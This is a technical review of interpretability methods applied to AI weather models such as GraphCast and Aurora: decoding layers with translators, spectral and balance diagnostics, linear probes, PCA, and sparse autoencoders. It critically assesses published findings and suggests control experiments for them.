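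In work on language models, *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) follows Belrose and colleagues in arguing that a lens trained on the model's own output cannot learn more than the model has computed. Translators fitted directly to ERA5 could have corrected GraphCast's mistakes, but training on v(16) does not reward such corrections. However, this limit applies to the whole network rather than the layer under study, because the target includes the computation of every later layer. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) notes that trained lenses can therefore "skip ahead" past intermediate representations. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the tuned lens skips more of the intermediate computation than the plain logit lens does.

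Each weather translator works on one node at a time, so it can use only information about the atmosphere near that node, apart from the small amount of mixing that the encoder and decoder do. Still, local information and a linear step are enough to reproduce about two-thirds of the variance in GraphCast's six-hour z500 change. It remains unclear whether the encoder has already made that forecast or has only arranged the information so that a linear map can make it.

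Several controls would help show whether the translators only change the basis or also add part of the forecast themselves. One is to restrict W to rotations, which can change the basis but have far less freedom to add a forecast. Another is to train the same translators on an encoder with random weights and measure their skill. A third is to measure the skill of a linear regression from the nearby input values to the forecast change. The study's main text reports no such control. It refers to supplementary training curves, channel maps, spectra and the comparison between single and chained translators, but none of these tests whether the translators add to the forecast.

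Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens relied on the same directions as the network in their language models. They found the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, removed each from the real latent state, and let the remaining layers run. In one Pythia model, the effects on the lens and on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model. The same experiment could be run in GraphCast to show whether the translated forecasts depend on the directions the processor uses, though even close agreement would not rule out skipping.

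The test dates are a smaller concern. All 48 fall in 2020, and most were probably among the translators' training forecasts, but memorisation is unlikely to explain much. Each translated GraphCast channel is a regression with 513 coefficients, fitted to about 48 million vectors, which is a lot of data even though neighbouring vectors are similar. Slow anomalies could still inflate the scores, but running the published translators on another year would settle that with little effort.

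Every translator is trained to match the state that produces the forecast for six hours ahead (24 in ArchesWeather), so every decoded map is an estimate for that time, whatever the layer holds. The method therefore cannot show whether a layer still describes the present. Some layers may do so, since the cyclone features that Liu and colleagues found in GraphCast's early layers fit the storm's current position better than its future one. Decoding also returns only the variables that the model forecasts. In slides on an earlier version of the work, Beylich and colleagues list the lack of direct access to interpretable latent features as its main limitation.

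### Large scales before small ones

Subtracting the map decoded before a block from the map decoded after it shows what that block contributed. In GraphCast's forecast for 10 March 2020, the first blocks changed z500 over Europe and the North Atlantic in broad, smooth areas by up to about 300 m²/s², or 31 m in height. Blocks 14 and 15 made fine adjustments of up to about 40 m²/s², or 4 m. Changes to the wind at 10 m shrank from about 4.7 to 1.3 m/s. Narrow bands along the fronts south of Greenland and Iceland appeared in the early blocks, and several later blocks strengthened them.

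To put a number on the change in scale, Beylich and colleagues used the spectral centroid. They converted each difference map to spherical harmonics, measured the power P(ℓ) at every degree ℓ, and took the average degree weighted by power:

centroid = Σ ℓ P(ℓ) / Σ P(ℓ)

A higher centroid means finer structure. The distances in brackets below are half-wavelengths, roughly 20,000 km divided by the degree ℓ. The starting values are for the encoder and decoder alone, and the final values are for the last processor block.

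| | z500, start | z500, end | 10 m west–east wind, start | 10 m west–east wind, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 13 (1,500 km) | 71 (280 km) | 50 (400 km) | 69 (290 km) |
| Aurora | 27 (740 km) | 107 (190 km) | 72 (280 km) | 357 (60 km) |
| ArchesWeather | 12 (1,700 km) | 25 (800 km) | 18 (1,100 km) | 37 (540 km) |

All the centroids rise, but in GraphCast the wind centroid rises far less than the z500 centroid. The rise is smooth in GraphCast, while in Aurora it is interrupted at the start of the coarsest stage, where the changes jump back to larger scales.

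The centroid can rise with depth even if later blocks don't change small scales more than earlier blocks do. For example, a change with 90 units of power at degree 10 and 10 units at degree 100 has a centroid of 19. If the large-scale power drops to 10 units and the small-scale power stays the same, the centroid rises to 55. Since the changes shrink so much with depth, a good part of the trend probably reflects large-scale corrections coming to an end.

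Beylich and colleagues find the order intuitive because most atmospheric variance is at large scales, so adjusting those first reduces the loss fastest. However, the loss is computed only on the finished forecast, so training does not directly reward being nearly right after four blocks. The apparent order could also come from the translators. A least-squares estimate damps whatever it cannot predict, and fine detail is usually the hardest part to predict from an early layer, so early decodings would look smooth even if the first blocks had worked on all scales at once.

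Independent evidence makes it unlikely that this is the full explanation. *The physics of AI weather models* (Craig, Selz and colleagues, 2026), a companion study by the same four researchers, reports the same progression from large to small scales in GraphCast and Aurora. Their workshop slides describe a centroid computed in the latent space, apparently without translators, and show the progression in three versions of GraphCast. Drift has little effect on this kind of measurement, because rotating the channels in the same way at every node doesn't change the total power at each degree.

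### Geostrophic balance at each depth

Forecast error does not reveal whether the decoded fields fit together physically. For that, Beylich and colleagues turned to geostrophic balance. Away from the equator, the force that pushes air from high to low pressure nearly cancels the Coriolis force due to the Earth's rotation, so the wind blows along the pressure contours. On a pressure surface, the wind that would achieve exact balance has the speed

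|∇Φ| / |f|, with f = 2Ω sin φ

where Φ is geopotential, ∇Φ its horizontal gradient, Ω the Earth's rotation rate and φ the latitude. The rest of the actual wind is ageostrophic. The group divided the mean speed of the ageostrophic part by that of the geostrophic part, poleward of 20°. As a companion measure they took the ratio of divergence (air spreading out) to vorticity (air rotating), which is also small in balanced flow.

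After the group smoothed ERA5 to the detail that each model resolves, the finished forecasts of all three models showed nearly the same balance as the reanalysis. For the intermediate states, the group split the 500 hPa fields at degree 20, a half-wavelength of about 1,000 km. At larger scales, both ratios were 0.2 or less from the earliest layers, except that ArchesWeather's wind ratio began at 0.3 and reached 0.2 only in the last stage. At smaller scales, both ratios fell by about 30 per cent through the processor. The final wind ratio was close to ERA5's, and the final divergence ratio was lower than ERA5's.

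Beylich and colleagues infer that large-scale balance is "intrinsic to the forecast" and not a later correction. The GraphCast evidence for this is weaker than it appears, because the model adds its decoded change to an ERA5 field that is already balanced. Suppose the input wind at some place has a geostrophic part of 20 m/s and an ageostrophic part of 3 m/s, so the ratio of ageostrophic to geostrophic wind is 0.15. A badly balanced change that adds 2 m/s to the geostrophic part and 1 m/s to the ageostrophic part has a ratio of 0.5, but the resulting wind has a ratio of only 4/22, or 0.18. ArchesWeather also adds a change to its input, but its change is larger because it covers 24 hours, which may be why its early imbalance is visible.

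Aurora provides the better evidence because it outputs the complete new state, and its large scales are still balanced early. The other two models would be easy to test directly. The geostrophic relation is linear, so one can compute the ratio for the predicted change alone, without the input field.

### Are the layers solving an equation?

Craig and colleagues take the shrinking, ever finer updates as a clue to what kind of physics the networks might have learned. Their proposal starts from the residual stream, where each layer's update resembles the small step that a numerical solver adds to its solution. With very many layers, the sum would become a differential equation,

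dXₙ/ds = v(X₁, …, X_N, s)

where Xₙ is the latent vector at mesh point n and s is depth in the network, which plays the part of time within a single forecast step. Each mesh point then behaves like a particle moving through a space with as many dimensions as there are channels, and the other particles influence its velocity.

Craig and colleagues hypothesise that the particles follow a gradient flow of a quantity they call a learned free energy. The particles would always move in the direction that lowers this quantity fastest, and slow down as they approach its minimum. In their slides, Craig and colleagues give the free energy a term for interactions between pairs of particles, a term for each particle separately and an entropy term. They also argue that training favours direct paths from the first latent state to the last, and mark that step as "not rigorous". If the largest movements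 also correspond to the largest spatial scales, the theory predicts big, broad updates first and small, fine ones later, as observed.

The agreement is real, but it is weak evidence for a free energy, because any process of successive refinement would produce shrinking updates. The stages in Aurora and ArchesWeather fit the free-energy account less well, because their updates grow again at every change of resolution, which should not happen in a single descent towards one minimum. A stronger test would check whether a small push to channel a changes the velocity of channel b by the same amount as an equal push to b changes the velocity of a. Gradient flows have this symmetry, at least when distance in the latent space is Euclidean, and automatic differentiation could check for it in a trained model.

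Separate evidence supports the claim that different models learn the same description. Craig and colleagues tested whether the same pairs of latent vectors are similar in GraphCast and Aurora, counting only each vector's ten nearest neighbours. On the final latent states for January 2020, preliminary scores ran from about 0.5 in the winter mid-latitudes to 0.8 in the tropics, where 1 would be complete agreement. Versions of GraphCast scored about 0.95 with one another. In their slides, Craig and colleagues cite scores of 0.06 to 0.22 between language and vision models for comparison. However, both weather models learned to predict much the same atmosphere, and these states come from just before the decoder, where the two forecasts should be most alike. The models could therefore reach similar states through quite different calculations. Craig and colleagues also leave open what the latent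 coordinates mean and how the free energy would depend on them.

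## Probing for named physical quantities and mapping the main directions

Researchers can probe for anything they can label, such as a coastline, a heatwave or the amount of water in the soil, even if the weather model doesn't forecast it. If the probe works on weather it wasn't trained on, the latent vector must contain information about that quantity. The weather model may have computed this information or copied it from its input.

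### Fitting a linear probe

To probe GraphCast for soil moisture, a researcher would collect the latent vectors v at many mesh nodes and times, pair each with the ERA5 soil moisture y at the same place and time, and fit

ŷ = w · v + b

Here w is a list of 512 weights, one per channel, and b is a constant. The fit makes the average of (y − ŷ)² as small as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights to keep them stable. For a yes-or-no quantity, such as land or sea, logistic regression turns the same weighted sum into a probability:

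p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · v + b)))

The researcher then scores the probe on data held back from the fit. For a continuous quantity the usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the mean of y. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the mean scores 0. For yes-or-no quantities, accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the probe finds.

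Researchers keep the probe linear to limit what it can compute on its own. If a model stores the two components of the wind but never computes the wind speed, a probe with hidden layers could calculate the speed from the components, making it look as if the model represented speed. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) similarly warns that an adaptable probe may use its own capacity to approximate the physics instead of measuring the representation.

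Fitting both linear and nonlinear probes is still useful. If the nonlinear probe does much better, the information is present but not as a single direction. *Hyperspectral Variational Autoencoders for Joint Data Compression and Component Extraction* (2025) interprets poor linear scores this way.

### Ruling out the easy explanations

Much of the weather can be predicted from location and time alone. Suppose that place, season and hour account for 95 per cent of the global variance in near-surface temperature. A probe that captures only these factors will reach an R² of 0.95 without using any information about the day's weather. If the real probe scores 0.97, the result worth reporting is that it explains 40 per cent of the remaining variance. To control for this, researchers can compare the probe with a regression on location and time alone, or subtract the normal value from the target before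 fitting the probe. Gu and Last use a similar reference for GraphCast's features, comparing a feature's activation with its typical value on storm-free days at the same location and time of year.

Latent vectors also carry information that was already in the inputs, so the same probe should be run on the raw weather data. Munukutla, Oviedo and colleagues (2026), in *From Weather to Enhanced Weathering*, ran this control with small nonlinear decoders that predict how much carbon dioxide crushed rock removes from the air when farmers spread it on fields. The inputs were frozen encoder states from five weather models, raw ERA5 data, and ERA5 data shuffled between examples. On fields outside the training set, the rank correlation between predicted and measured removal was 0.29 for the best Aurora configuration, 0.22 for raw ERA5 and −0.01 for the shuffled data.

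Most of the ranking skill was therefore available without a weather model. Aurora's 0.29 is also somewhat inflated, because the team picked that configuration from about a dozen on the same test folds. The one clear advantage of the latent states was stability. With raw ERA5, the correlation fell to −0.02 on one of three training seeds, while the states of Aurora, GraphCast, FourCastNet 3 and a related spherical model stayed at 0.16 or above. The study aimed at prediction, so it does not examine what the states of FourCastNet 3 represent.

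A linear probe can succeed even on an untrained network, so such a network is a useful control. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, point out that a wide random network computes so many different nonlinear functions of its inputs that some weighted sum of its channels approximates almost any smooth function of them. They simulated this by passing two hidden quantities through 256 fixed cosine waves and then through a small network with random weights. With about 100 channels, a fifth of GraphCast's number, a linear probe recovered both quantities almost perfectly. The atmosphere has far more than two degrees of freedom, so a probe on GraphCast with random weights would do worse on a hard target, but how much worse would have to be tested.

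The last precaution is to test on different years from those used in training, which was not possible with the translators' 2020 data. If a researcher splits snapshots into training and test sets at random, many test cases will have a near copy six hours away in the training set. Neighbouring places cause the same problem, so Munukutla and colleagues merged their 264 fields into 101 groups before splitting them.

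*Tracing the Unlabeled Storm* (Anirudh, Sandeep and Kodamana, 2026) combines several of these controls in a study of a regional model of the South Asian monsoon. The model learned from wind, humidity, geopotential and outgoing infrared radiation, but not from rainfall. The team removed the seasonal cycle and kept 2018 to 2025 for testing. Linear probes recovered the model's five input fields with R² between 0.67 and 0.85, and a nonlinear probe raised R² by at most 0.02. R² was 0.128 higher with a trained backbone than with a random one.

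They also tested whether the model's predicted latent states are more informative about future rain than the latest observed state. Over seven days, the R² was 0.174 for the predicted states and 0.084 for the observed one. Both values are low, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 0.01 to 0.18. Still, this kind of comparison helps distinguish forecasting from storing information about the current state, and published probes of global models rarely include it.

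### Land, sea and extreme heat in Aurora's encoder

Richards and Balan (2026) fitted logistic probes to the output of Aurora's encoder, before any processor block. Their paper, *Latent Representations of Land–Sea Boundaries and Extreme Temperature in Aurora's Encoder*, is a two-page student abstract for the AAAI conference. For the land–sea probe, they held out every patch between 120° and 210° E, a quarter of the globe that includes East Asia and Australia. The probe correctly classified 99.87 per cent of the test patches. Most of its errors were along coasts, where the boundary is ambiguous.

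The split is a good one, because the probe could not succeed by memorising the training coastlines. The target is the problem. Aurora receives a land–sea mask as an input. Richards and Balan acknowledge this and argue that nothing guarantees the latent space will reflect it. In principle that is true, but the architecture makes it very likely. The encoder's design appears in *Finetuning a Weather Foundation Model with Lightweight Decoders for Unseen Physical Processes* (Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2025): one linear layer maps the surface and static fields of each patch to 512 numbers. There are four weather fields and three static ones, at two times and 16 grid points:

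7 × 2 × 16 = 224 numbers

A linear map from 224 numbers to 512 normally loses no information, even if its weights are random, so a linear probe placed directly after it could recover the mask at every grid point. The result shows that the encoder's further steps don't blur the mask. It is little evidence of what Aurora has learned, because an untrained encoder might do nearly as well, and the abstract does not report testing one.

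The heat probes have a similar weakness, because 2 m temperature is also an input. Richards and Balan marked a patch as extreme if its temperature exceeded a given percentile for Europe, and fitted a separate probe for each percentile.

| Threshold | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75th percentile | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.939 |
| 90th percentile | 0.969 | 0.935 | 0.865 |
| 95th percentile | 0.976 | 0.897 | 0.813 |
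| 99th percentile | 0.992 | 0.917 | 0.775 |

Accuracy rises while recall falls because extremes become rarer as the threshold rises. The three scores in each row together imply that about half of all patches were positive at the lowest threshold and about 3 per cent at the highest. At the 99th percentile, a probe that never reported an extreme would therefore be right about 97 per cent of the time. The real probe is right 99.2 per cent of the time but misses nearly a quarter of the extremes.

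The falling recall doesn't establish Richards and Balan's conclusion that the encoder underestimates rare extremes. Logistic regression usually predicts a positive when p exceeds 0.5, and it tends to miss positives when there are few examples of them. Lowering the cutoff would raise recall and somewhat reduce precision, without any change to Aurora. A linear regression predicting temperature itself would be a more direct test. If its errors grew at high temperatures, but those of the same regression on the raw inputs did not, the encoder would be losing information about extremes.

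The abstract's results are based on ten samples. *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder* (Richards and Balan, 2025), a longer paper, uses ten consecutive six-hourly states from 13 to 16 July 2024, and recall falls similarly, from 0.951 to 0.795. Because the data cover only two and a half days, they include no independent weather to test on.

That paper adds a target that Aurora does not receive directly. The K-index estimates the potential for thunderstorms from temperature T and dew point D (a measure of humidity) at three pressure levels:

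K = (T₈₅₀ − T₅₀₀) + D₈₅₀ − (T₇₀₀ − D₇₀₀)

Probes found 98 per cent of the patches at the lower threshold, K20, and 92 per cent at the higher one, K35. The index is a somewhat better test than the coastline, but it is a plain sum of quantities that Aurora's inputs determine almost completely.

Richards and Balan also take the land–sea scores as a sign that Aurora "heavily relies on this feature". They cite a correlation of 0.98 between each vector's position along w and the probability the probe assigns to it. But the probe computes that probability from that position, so the correlation reflects the shape of the probe's curve and doesn't show whether Aurora uses the feature.

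### Soil moisture and rainfall from a frozen model

Lehmann and colleagues chose target variables that Aurora had never received or predicted. They froze the model and trained a separate decoder for each variable on the state that Aurora's processor outputs. Each decoder is a small nonlinear network with about 300,000 parameters, which makes it more powerful than a linear probe. They trained the decoders on 17,000 states from 2002 to 2014 and tested them on all of 2020. For comparison, they also fine-tuned all of Aurora with the new variables added to its inputs and outputs.

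The table gives the correlation between predicted and reference maps, six hours ahead.

| Variable | Frozen Aurora, small decoder | Fully fine-tuned Aurora |
|---|---|---|
| Soil moisture | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Potential evaporation | 0.958 | 0.992 |
| Precipitation | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Runoff | 0.42 | 0.56 |

In a separate experiment, decoders of the same design predicted eight energy fluxes at the surface and the top of the atmosphere. For surface heat fluxes and thermal radiation, their errors were close to those of ACE2, a model trained to predict such fluxes. The decoders did worse on sunlight at the surface, which covers only half the globe at a time and is unlike any field that Aurora forecasts.

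The decoder missed the snowmelt that feeds much of the runoff in Siberia's Ob basin from April to September, while the fine-tuned model learned it. The decoder also failed on terrestrial water storage, which includes groundwater. Its soil moisture predictions followed the seasons but changed too quickly from day to day, as if it were tracking the weather rather than the soil.

Lehmann and colleagues infer from this pattern that Aurora's latent space captures meaningful physical relationships. The decoder does well on potential evaporation, which depends mostly on wind, temperature and pressure, all of which Aurora forecasts. It does badly on snowmelt and groundwater, which depend on processes outside the model. A second explanation fits the pattern equally well. Aurora may store only wind, temperature, pressure and humidity, and the decoder itself may have learned from 17,000 examples how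 evaporation depends on them. Training the same decoder on Aurora's finished forecasts, or on the ERA5 inputs, would help distinguish the two explanations. The results for rock weathering suggest that a decoder trained on the raw inputs could do nearly as well.

Other features of the set-up make the scores hard to interpret as evidence about the latent state. Soil moisture differs enormously between the Sahara and the Amazon, so a fixed map of its average values would correlate well with any day's map. The study compares the decoder with other forecasting models, not with such a map. The fine-tuned Aurora is not a fair upper bound, because it receives the current soil moisture, which hardly changes in six hours. For rainfall, the decoder's correlation is close to GraphCast's (0.71 and 0.70) when the reference is the merged satellite and gauge dataset on which the decoder was trained. Against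 ERA5, the decoder's correlation is 0.62 and GraphCast's is 0.92.

It is also unclear which part of Aurora is responsible for the result, because half of the channels in the processor's output are copied from the state after block 6 by a skip connection. Fitting a separate decoder to each half would be an easy way to check.

The study shows that Aurora's final state retains enough information about the atmosphere for a small network to estimate related quantities for unseen years. This has practical use because the decoders trained about twice as fast as the full model. The study does not show that Aurora computes evaporation or rainfall when it makes a forecast.

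### Principal components and cosine similarity

Probing requires a label chosen in advance, whereas in unsupervised mapping the researcher first finds the directions that stand out in the latent vectors and then looks for a meteorological match.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. It subtracts the mean vector v̄ and computes the covariance matrix

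C = average of (v − v̄)(v − v̄)ᵀ

The principal components are the vectors u that satisfy Cu = λu, where λ is the variance along u. The first component, u₁, has the largest variance, λ₁, and its share of the total variance is λ₁ divided by the sum of all the λ. The dot product of u₁ and v − v̄ at each node is a single number, which a researcher can map and compare with the weather.

The directions PCA finds depend heavily on the sample. In their longer paper, Richards and Balan applied PCA to surface vectors from two and a half days, and the first component separated much of the land from the sea. Seasonal changes cannot appear in so short a period. With a sample from one region over a whole year, the first component would be more likely to reflect the seasons than the coastline.

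Cosine similarity compares two vectors by the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Researchers can pick one node, such as one in the middle of a storm, and map how similar every other node is to it. Unlike PCA, cosine similarity does not subtract the mean. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) deviate from their mean in exactly opposite directions, yet their cosine similarity is 0.98 because they share the same large first entry. A few channels with large constant values can therefore make nodes across the whole globe look similar.

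### Troughs and humidity in GraphCast

Tempest and colleagues built both methods into an open-source viewer for GraphCast's latent states. The user picks a forecast and draws a circle on a weather map. The tool finds the mesh nodes inside the circle and shows global maps of their most strongly activated channels (15 in the case studies). It fits PCA to only those nodes and applies the resulting directions to the whole globe. For cosine similarity, it picks one node at random from the circle and compares it with all the others. It can also apply a translator to earlier layers.

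In their first case study, Tempest and colleagues looked for the large waves of the mid-latitude westerlies. They drew a circle of 20° radius around a trough, or southward dip of low pressure, over North America on 9 March 2016. At GraphCast's last layer, the first component was negative to the west of the trough and positive to the east. The same pair of signs appeared at other troughs around the Northern Hemisphere, and more weakly in the Southern. A day later, a trough south of Greenland had moved east and its pair had moved with it. A circle around an Atlantic trough on 1 June 2017 also gave a pair, but it tilted the opposite way, and the pattern around the hemisphere was fainter.

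A pattern that travels with the weather cannot be a fixed map of geography, but it is less certain what the pattern represents. It could be the north–south wind, which has the same pair of signs because it blows towards the equator west of a Northern Hemisphere trough and towards the pole east of it. It could also be the six-hour change in the height of a pressure surface, since an eastward-moving trough lowers the heights ahead of it and raises those behind. The second reading is attractive for the last layer because GraphCast's decoder has to turn that layer into a change. Correlating the component with both fields over a few hundred forecasts could show which one it follows more closely.

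Cosine similarity showed no obvious pattern when starting from the North American circle. Starting from a smaller circle over the Atlantic, at 50° N and 48° W, it showed the waves but not the North American trough. Tempest and colleagues suggest that pressure heights there were not low enough. The pattern remained but was weaker when all 512 channels were used instead of the top 15.

The second case study used a circular region over the Sahel, where moist air from the Gulf of Guinea meets the dry air of the Sahara. The first component closely resembled specific humidity near the ground, both inside and outside the circle. High values of both reached the northern border of Nigeria on 2 June 2017, but only the middle of the country on 2 December 2016. The component also showed a swirl of moist air over the Atlantic. The match weakened at around 50° latitude.

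Five of the six channels that contributed most to the humidity component were the same on both dates, which suggests a stable direction. Channels 360 and 464 were also among the leading channels for the troughs. Tempest and colleagues leave open whether this overlap reflects a physical link between waves and moisture or channels that take part in unrelated patterns. The second would be expected if individual channels have no special meaning. Channel 360 is also active over most of Africa, for unknown reasons.

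These are hypotheses, as the team says, and the evidence for them is visual. The case studies cover five forecasts and give no correlation coefficients. A 20° circle contains about 310 of the small model's 10,242 nodes, fewer than the number of channels, and neighbouring nodes are similar, so the directions are based on little data. Users also choose the region, the date and the variable to compare, which makes chance resemblances more likely.

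The leading trough channels looked almost the same at layer 4 as at layer 16, and the team suggests that some large-scale features may form early. But the layer-4 maps had passed through a translator trained to reproduce layer 16, which may explain some of the similarity.

### Seasons and storms in Aurora

Kasteleyn and Lucic compared whole days instead of nodes. They took Aurora's bottleneck states over a box around the United States in 2005 and reduced each sample to three statistics per channel:

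s = [mean(Z), std(Z), rms(Z)]

where Z holds the latent values inside the box, std is the standard deviation and rms the root mean square. The third statistic adds little, because rms² = mean² + std². They standardised these summaries and applied PCA.

The winter–summer direction is the first component and accounts for 24.1 per cent of the variance. It was very stable when the pair resampled the days 1,000 times, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the original direction.

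A seasonal axis is unsurprising, and part of it may come from the date rather than the weather. Aurora receives the date as an input, as it does the land–sea mask. It encodes the absolute time and, as *Xaurora* (2026) describes, adds that encoding to the output of its encoder. Running the model on January weather with a July date would show how much of the axis depends on the date and how much on the atmosphere.

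The 17 stormy days were those when the wind reached 24 m/s somewhere in the box, and on the 30 calm days it stayed at or below 15 m/s. The two groups were mixed together on the leading components. The third component was unstable, with an average similarity of only 0.650 under resampling. Projecting the days onto the line between the two group averages, w = μ(storm) − μ(calm), gave two distributions with different centres and a large overlap.

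Storms do not stand out from the other days along the directions of greatest variance or along the line between the two groups' averages. The paper's conclusion that storms form no linearly separable cluster can't be literally right, because each of the 47 days is described by many more than 47 numbers. Some flat boundary will therefore almost certainly separate any two groups of these days, even groups drawn at random. The proper test of separability would be a logistic probe with a penalty on its weights, evaluated on storms from other years.

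A rough calculation shows how easily averaging over the box could hide a storm. The box covers about 15 million km², and the inner 200 km of a hurricane about 126,000 km², or 0.8 per cent. If the hurricane shifts a channel by five standard deviations there, the regional mean moves by only 0.04 standard deviations. The regional standard deviation grows by about 10 per cent, but ordinary fronts and air masses may well change it by as much from one day to the next. The definition of a storm blurs the comparison further, because a single windy grid point counts as a storm even if the air isn't rotating. Kasteleyn and Lucic mention this limit.

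PCA would probably miss cyclones even without pooling. Suppose the latent vector has 512 channels with a variance of 1 each, for a total variance of 512. If a cyclone shifts the vector by 20 units in one direction and cyclones cover one node in 10,000, they add 20² / 10,000 = 0.04 to the total, or less than 0.01 per cent. No leading component would point in that direction, but a linear probe could detect the shift almost perfectly.

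Kutluozen and colleagues measure this gap by running the regression backwards, calculating how much of the variance in the latent vector the known quantity explains. For their wide random networks, the forward R² was close to 1 and the backward R² was about 0.2. MacMillan and Ouellette found a direction that marks cyclones at single nodes of GraphCast, so the absence of storms from Aurora's pooled components is weak evidence that Aurora lacks such a direction.

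Kasteleyn and Lucic's attribution test suggests that some storm structure does affect Aurora's output. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the latent values over Europe and passes relevance back through each layer to the input fields. For the Great Storm of 1987, they masked the 1 per cent of input pixels with the highest relevance in a North Atlantic sector, then masked 1 per cent at random instead, and compared how much each changed Aurora's forecast of sea-level pressure over Europe. The mean squared change was 5.30 × 10⁴ for the most relevant pixels and 1.60 × 10⁴ for the random ones, a ratio of 3.31.

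If the pressures are in pascals, the typical changes were 2.3 and 1.3 hPa, a factor of 1.8 in ordinary units. The ratio compares each masked forecast with the unmasked one, not with the observed storm, so it measures influence rather than loss of accuracy. Random pixels are also a weak baseline, because the sector reaches from 20° to 80° N and far out into the Atlantic, and many of its pixels can hardly affect Europe within one forecast step. Masking random groups of pixels at the same distance from Europe as the storm would show whether Aurora responds to the fronts in particular or to anything nearby.

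## Training a sparse dictionary on latent states

Principal component analysis gives at most 512 orthogonal directions for a 512-channel vector, and every mesh node shares them. A sparse dictionary has thousands of directions, which need not be orthogonal, and it reconstructs each latent vector from only a few of them. Those few can differ from node to node, so a direction that matters only under tropical cyclones can be left out everywhere else.

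Researchers usually learn such a dictionary with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a method developed on language models. King, Pettersen and colleagues applied it to geophysical machine-learning models in *Leveraging sparse autoencoders to reveal interpretable features in geophysical models* (2025), which Liu and colleagues cite as a forerunner. MacMillan and Ouellette, at Stanford, then trained SAEs on GraphCast in December 2025, and most later work on that model follows their set-up.

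### One GraphCast node, 32 directions

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns a latent vector v into a list of feature activations α, and the decoder turns the activations back into an approximate latent vector v̂:

α = TopK( W_enc (v − b) )

v̂ = W_dec α + b

The SAE's encoder and decoder are separate from GraphCast's. In the dictionary that MacMillan and Ouellette use for most of their examples, W_enc has 4,096 rows of 512 weights, and W_dec has 4,096 columns of 512 weights. Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary. The constant b is a vector of 512 numbers. The SAE has about 4.2 million parameters, compared with GraphCast's 36.7 million.

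For a single node, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Subtract b from the node's 512 numbers.
2. Multiply the result by each row of W_enc and add up, which gives 4,096 scores, one per feature.
3. Keep the 32 largest scores and set the other 4,064 to zero. This is the TopK step, with k = 32.
4. Multiply each of the 32 surviving directions by its score, add them together, and add b.

The result is again 512 numbers, which training makes as close as possible to the original ones. MacMillan and Ouellette fix the length of every direction at 1, so a feature with an activation of 5 contributes a vector of length 5. Otherwise, the SAE could double a direction's length and halve its activation without changing the output, which would make the size of an activation arbitrary.

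The encoder needs its own weights because the directions overlap. In a two-channel space with directions w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the vector v = 5w₂ = (3, 4) contains only the second direction. Its dot product with w₁ is still 3, which would wrongly indicate that w₁ is present. An encoder row of (1, −0.75) gives 0 for v and still gives 1 for w₁. With 4,096 directions in 512 channels, no set of rows can cancel every overlap, so the method relies on few features being present at once.

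The activations are also compact. Storing 32 activations and their positions takes about 192 bytes per node, compared with 2,048 bytes for the latent vector and 16,384 bytes for all 4,096 activations. For 40 years of weather, the 32 activations and their positions take roughly 0.5 TB, the latent vectors 4.9 TB, and the full set of activations 39 TB.

A rough calculation shows why a dictionary can find cyclones that principal components miss. In the earlier example, a large shift at one node in 10,000 added 0.04 to a total variance of 512. This is small compared with the variance of about 1 along each of the directions in a principal component analysis. If 4,096 dictionary features shared the total variance equally, each would carry 0.125. A cyclone feature carrying 0.04 would have about a third of that average, which would be fairly typical for a feature in the dictionary.

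### Dead features and the auxiliary loss

The main training loss is the squared length of the error e = v − v̂. With TopK, a feature outside the top 32 has no effect on v̂, so the training step does not change its weights. A feature that starts badly may therefore never enter the top 32 and never improve, in which case researchers call it dead.

MacMillan and Ouellette count a feature as dead if it has not entered the top k for the last 5,000,000 latent vectors. They then add a term to the loss, following a method from work on language models:

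loss = ‖e‖² + β ‖e − ê‖², with β = 1/32

Here ê is a reconstruction of the error from the 512 dead features with the highest scores. This auxiliary loss trains dead features to capture what the live features miss. Its small weight β keeps it from disturbing the main reconstruction.

Five million vectors make up 122 snapshots of the globe, or a month of six-hourly weather. A cyclone feature would not count as dead under this rule, since cyclones cover about four nodes per snapshot. A feature for something that occurs at one node every few months would count as dead most of the time, and the auxiliary loss would keep moving its direction away from that phenomenon. If the vectors arrive in date order, a feature for a seasonal phenomenon can also count as dead for part of every year, so it is better to shuffle them.

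The older way to make activations sparse is an L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of all the activations to the loss. MacMillan and Ouellette tried this in preliminary experiments and dropped it. A small set of features became active at every node while the rest of the dictionary went largely unused, and they found this harder to control with L1 than with TopK. The L1 penalty also sets the number of active features only indirectly, through λ, so researchers have to find a suitable λ by trial and error, and the storage saving is not guaranteed.

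It has another drawback, which follows from the algebra. If a feature is truly present with strength a, the SAE minimises (a − α)² + λα, and the minimum is at

α = a − λ/2

Every activation therefore comes out too small by the same amount, which removes weak features. TopK does not shrink activations this way, but it gives every node exactly k features, whether the node lies in a hurricane or under a calm subtropical high.

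### The GraphCast training run

MacMillan and Ouellette trained SAEs on layer 8 with k = 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 and with dictionaries of 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 features. Each training step used a batch of 8,192 latent vectors, a fifth of one snapshot, and the learning rate was fixed at 3 × 10⁻⁴. The error leveled off after roughly 20 years of weather data, which is 1.2 billion vectors, or about 146,000 steps.

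For each dictionary size, the error on held-out data followed an approximate power law in k:

error ≈ c k^(−p)

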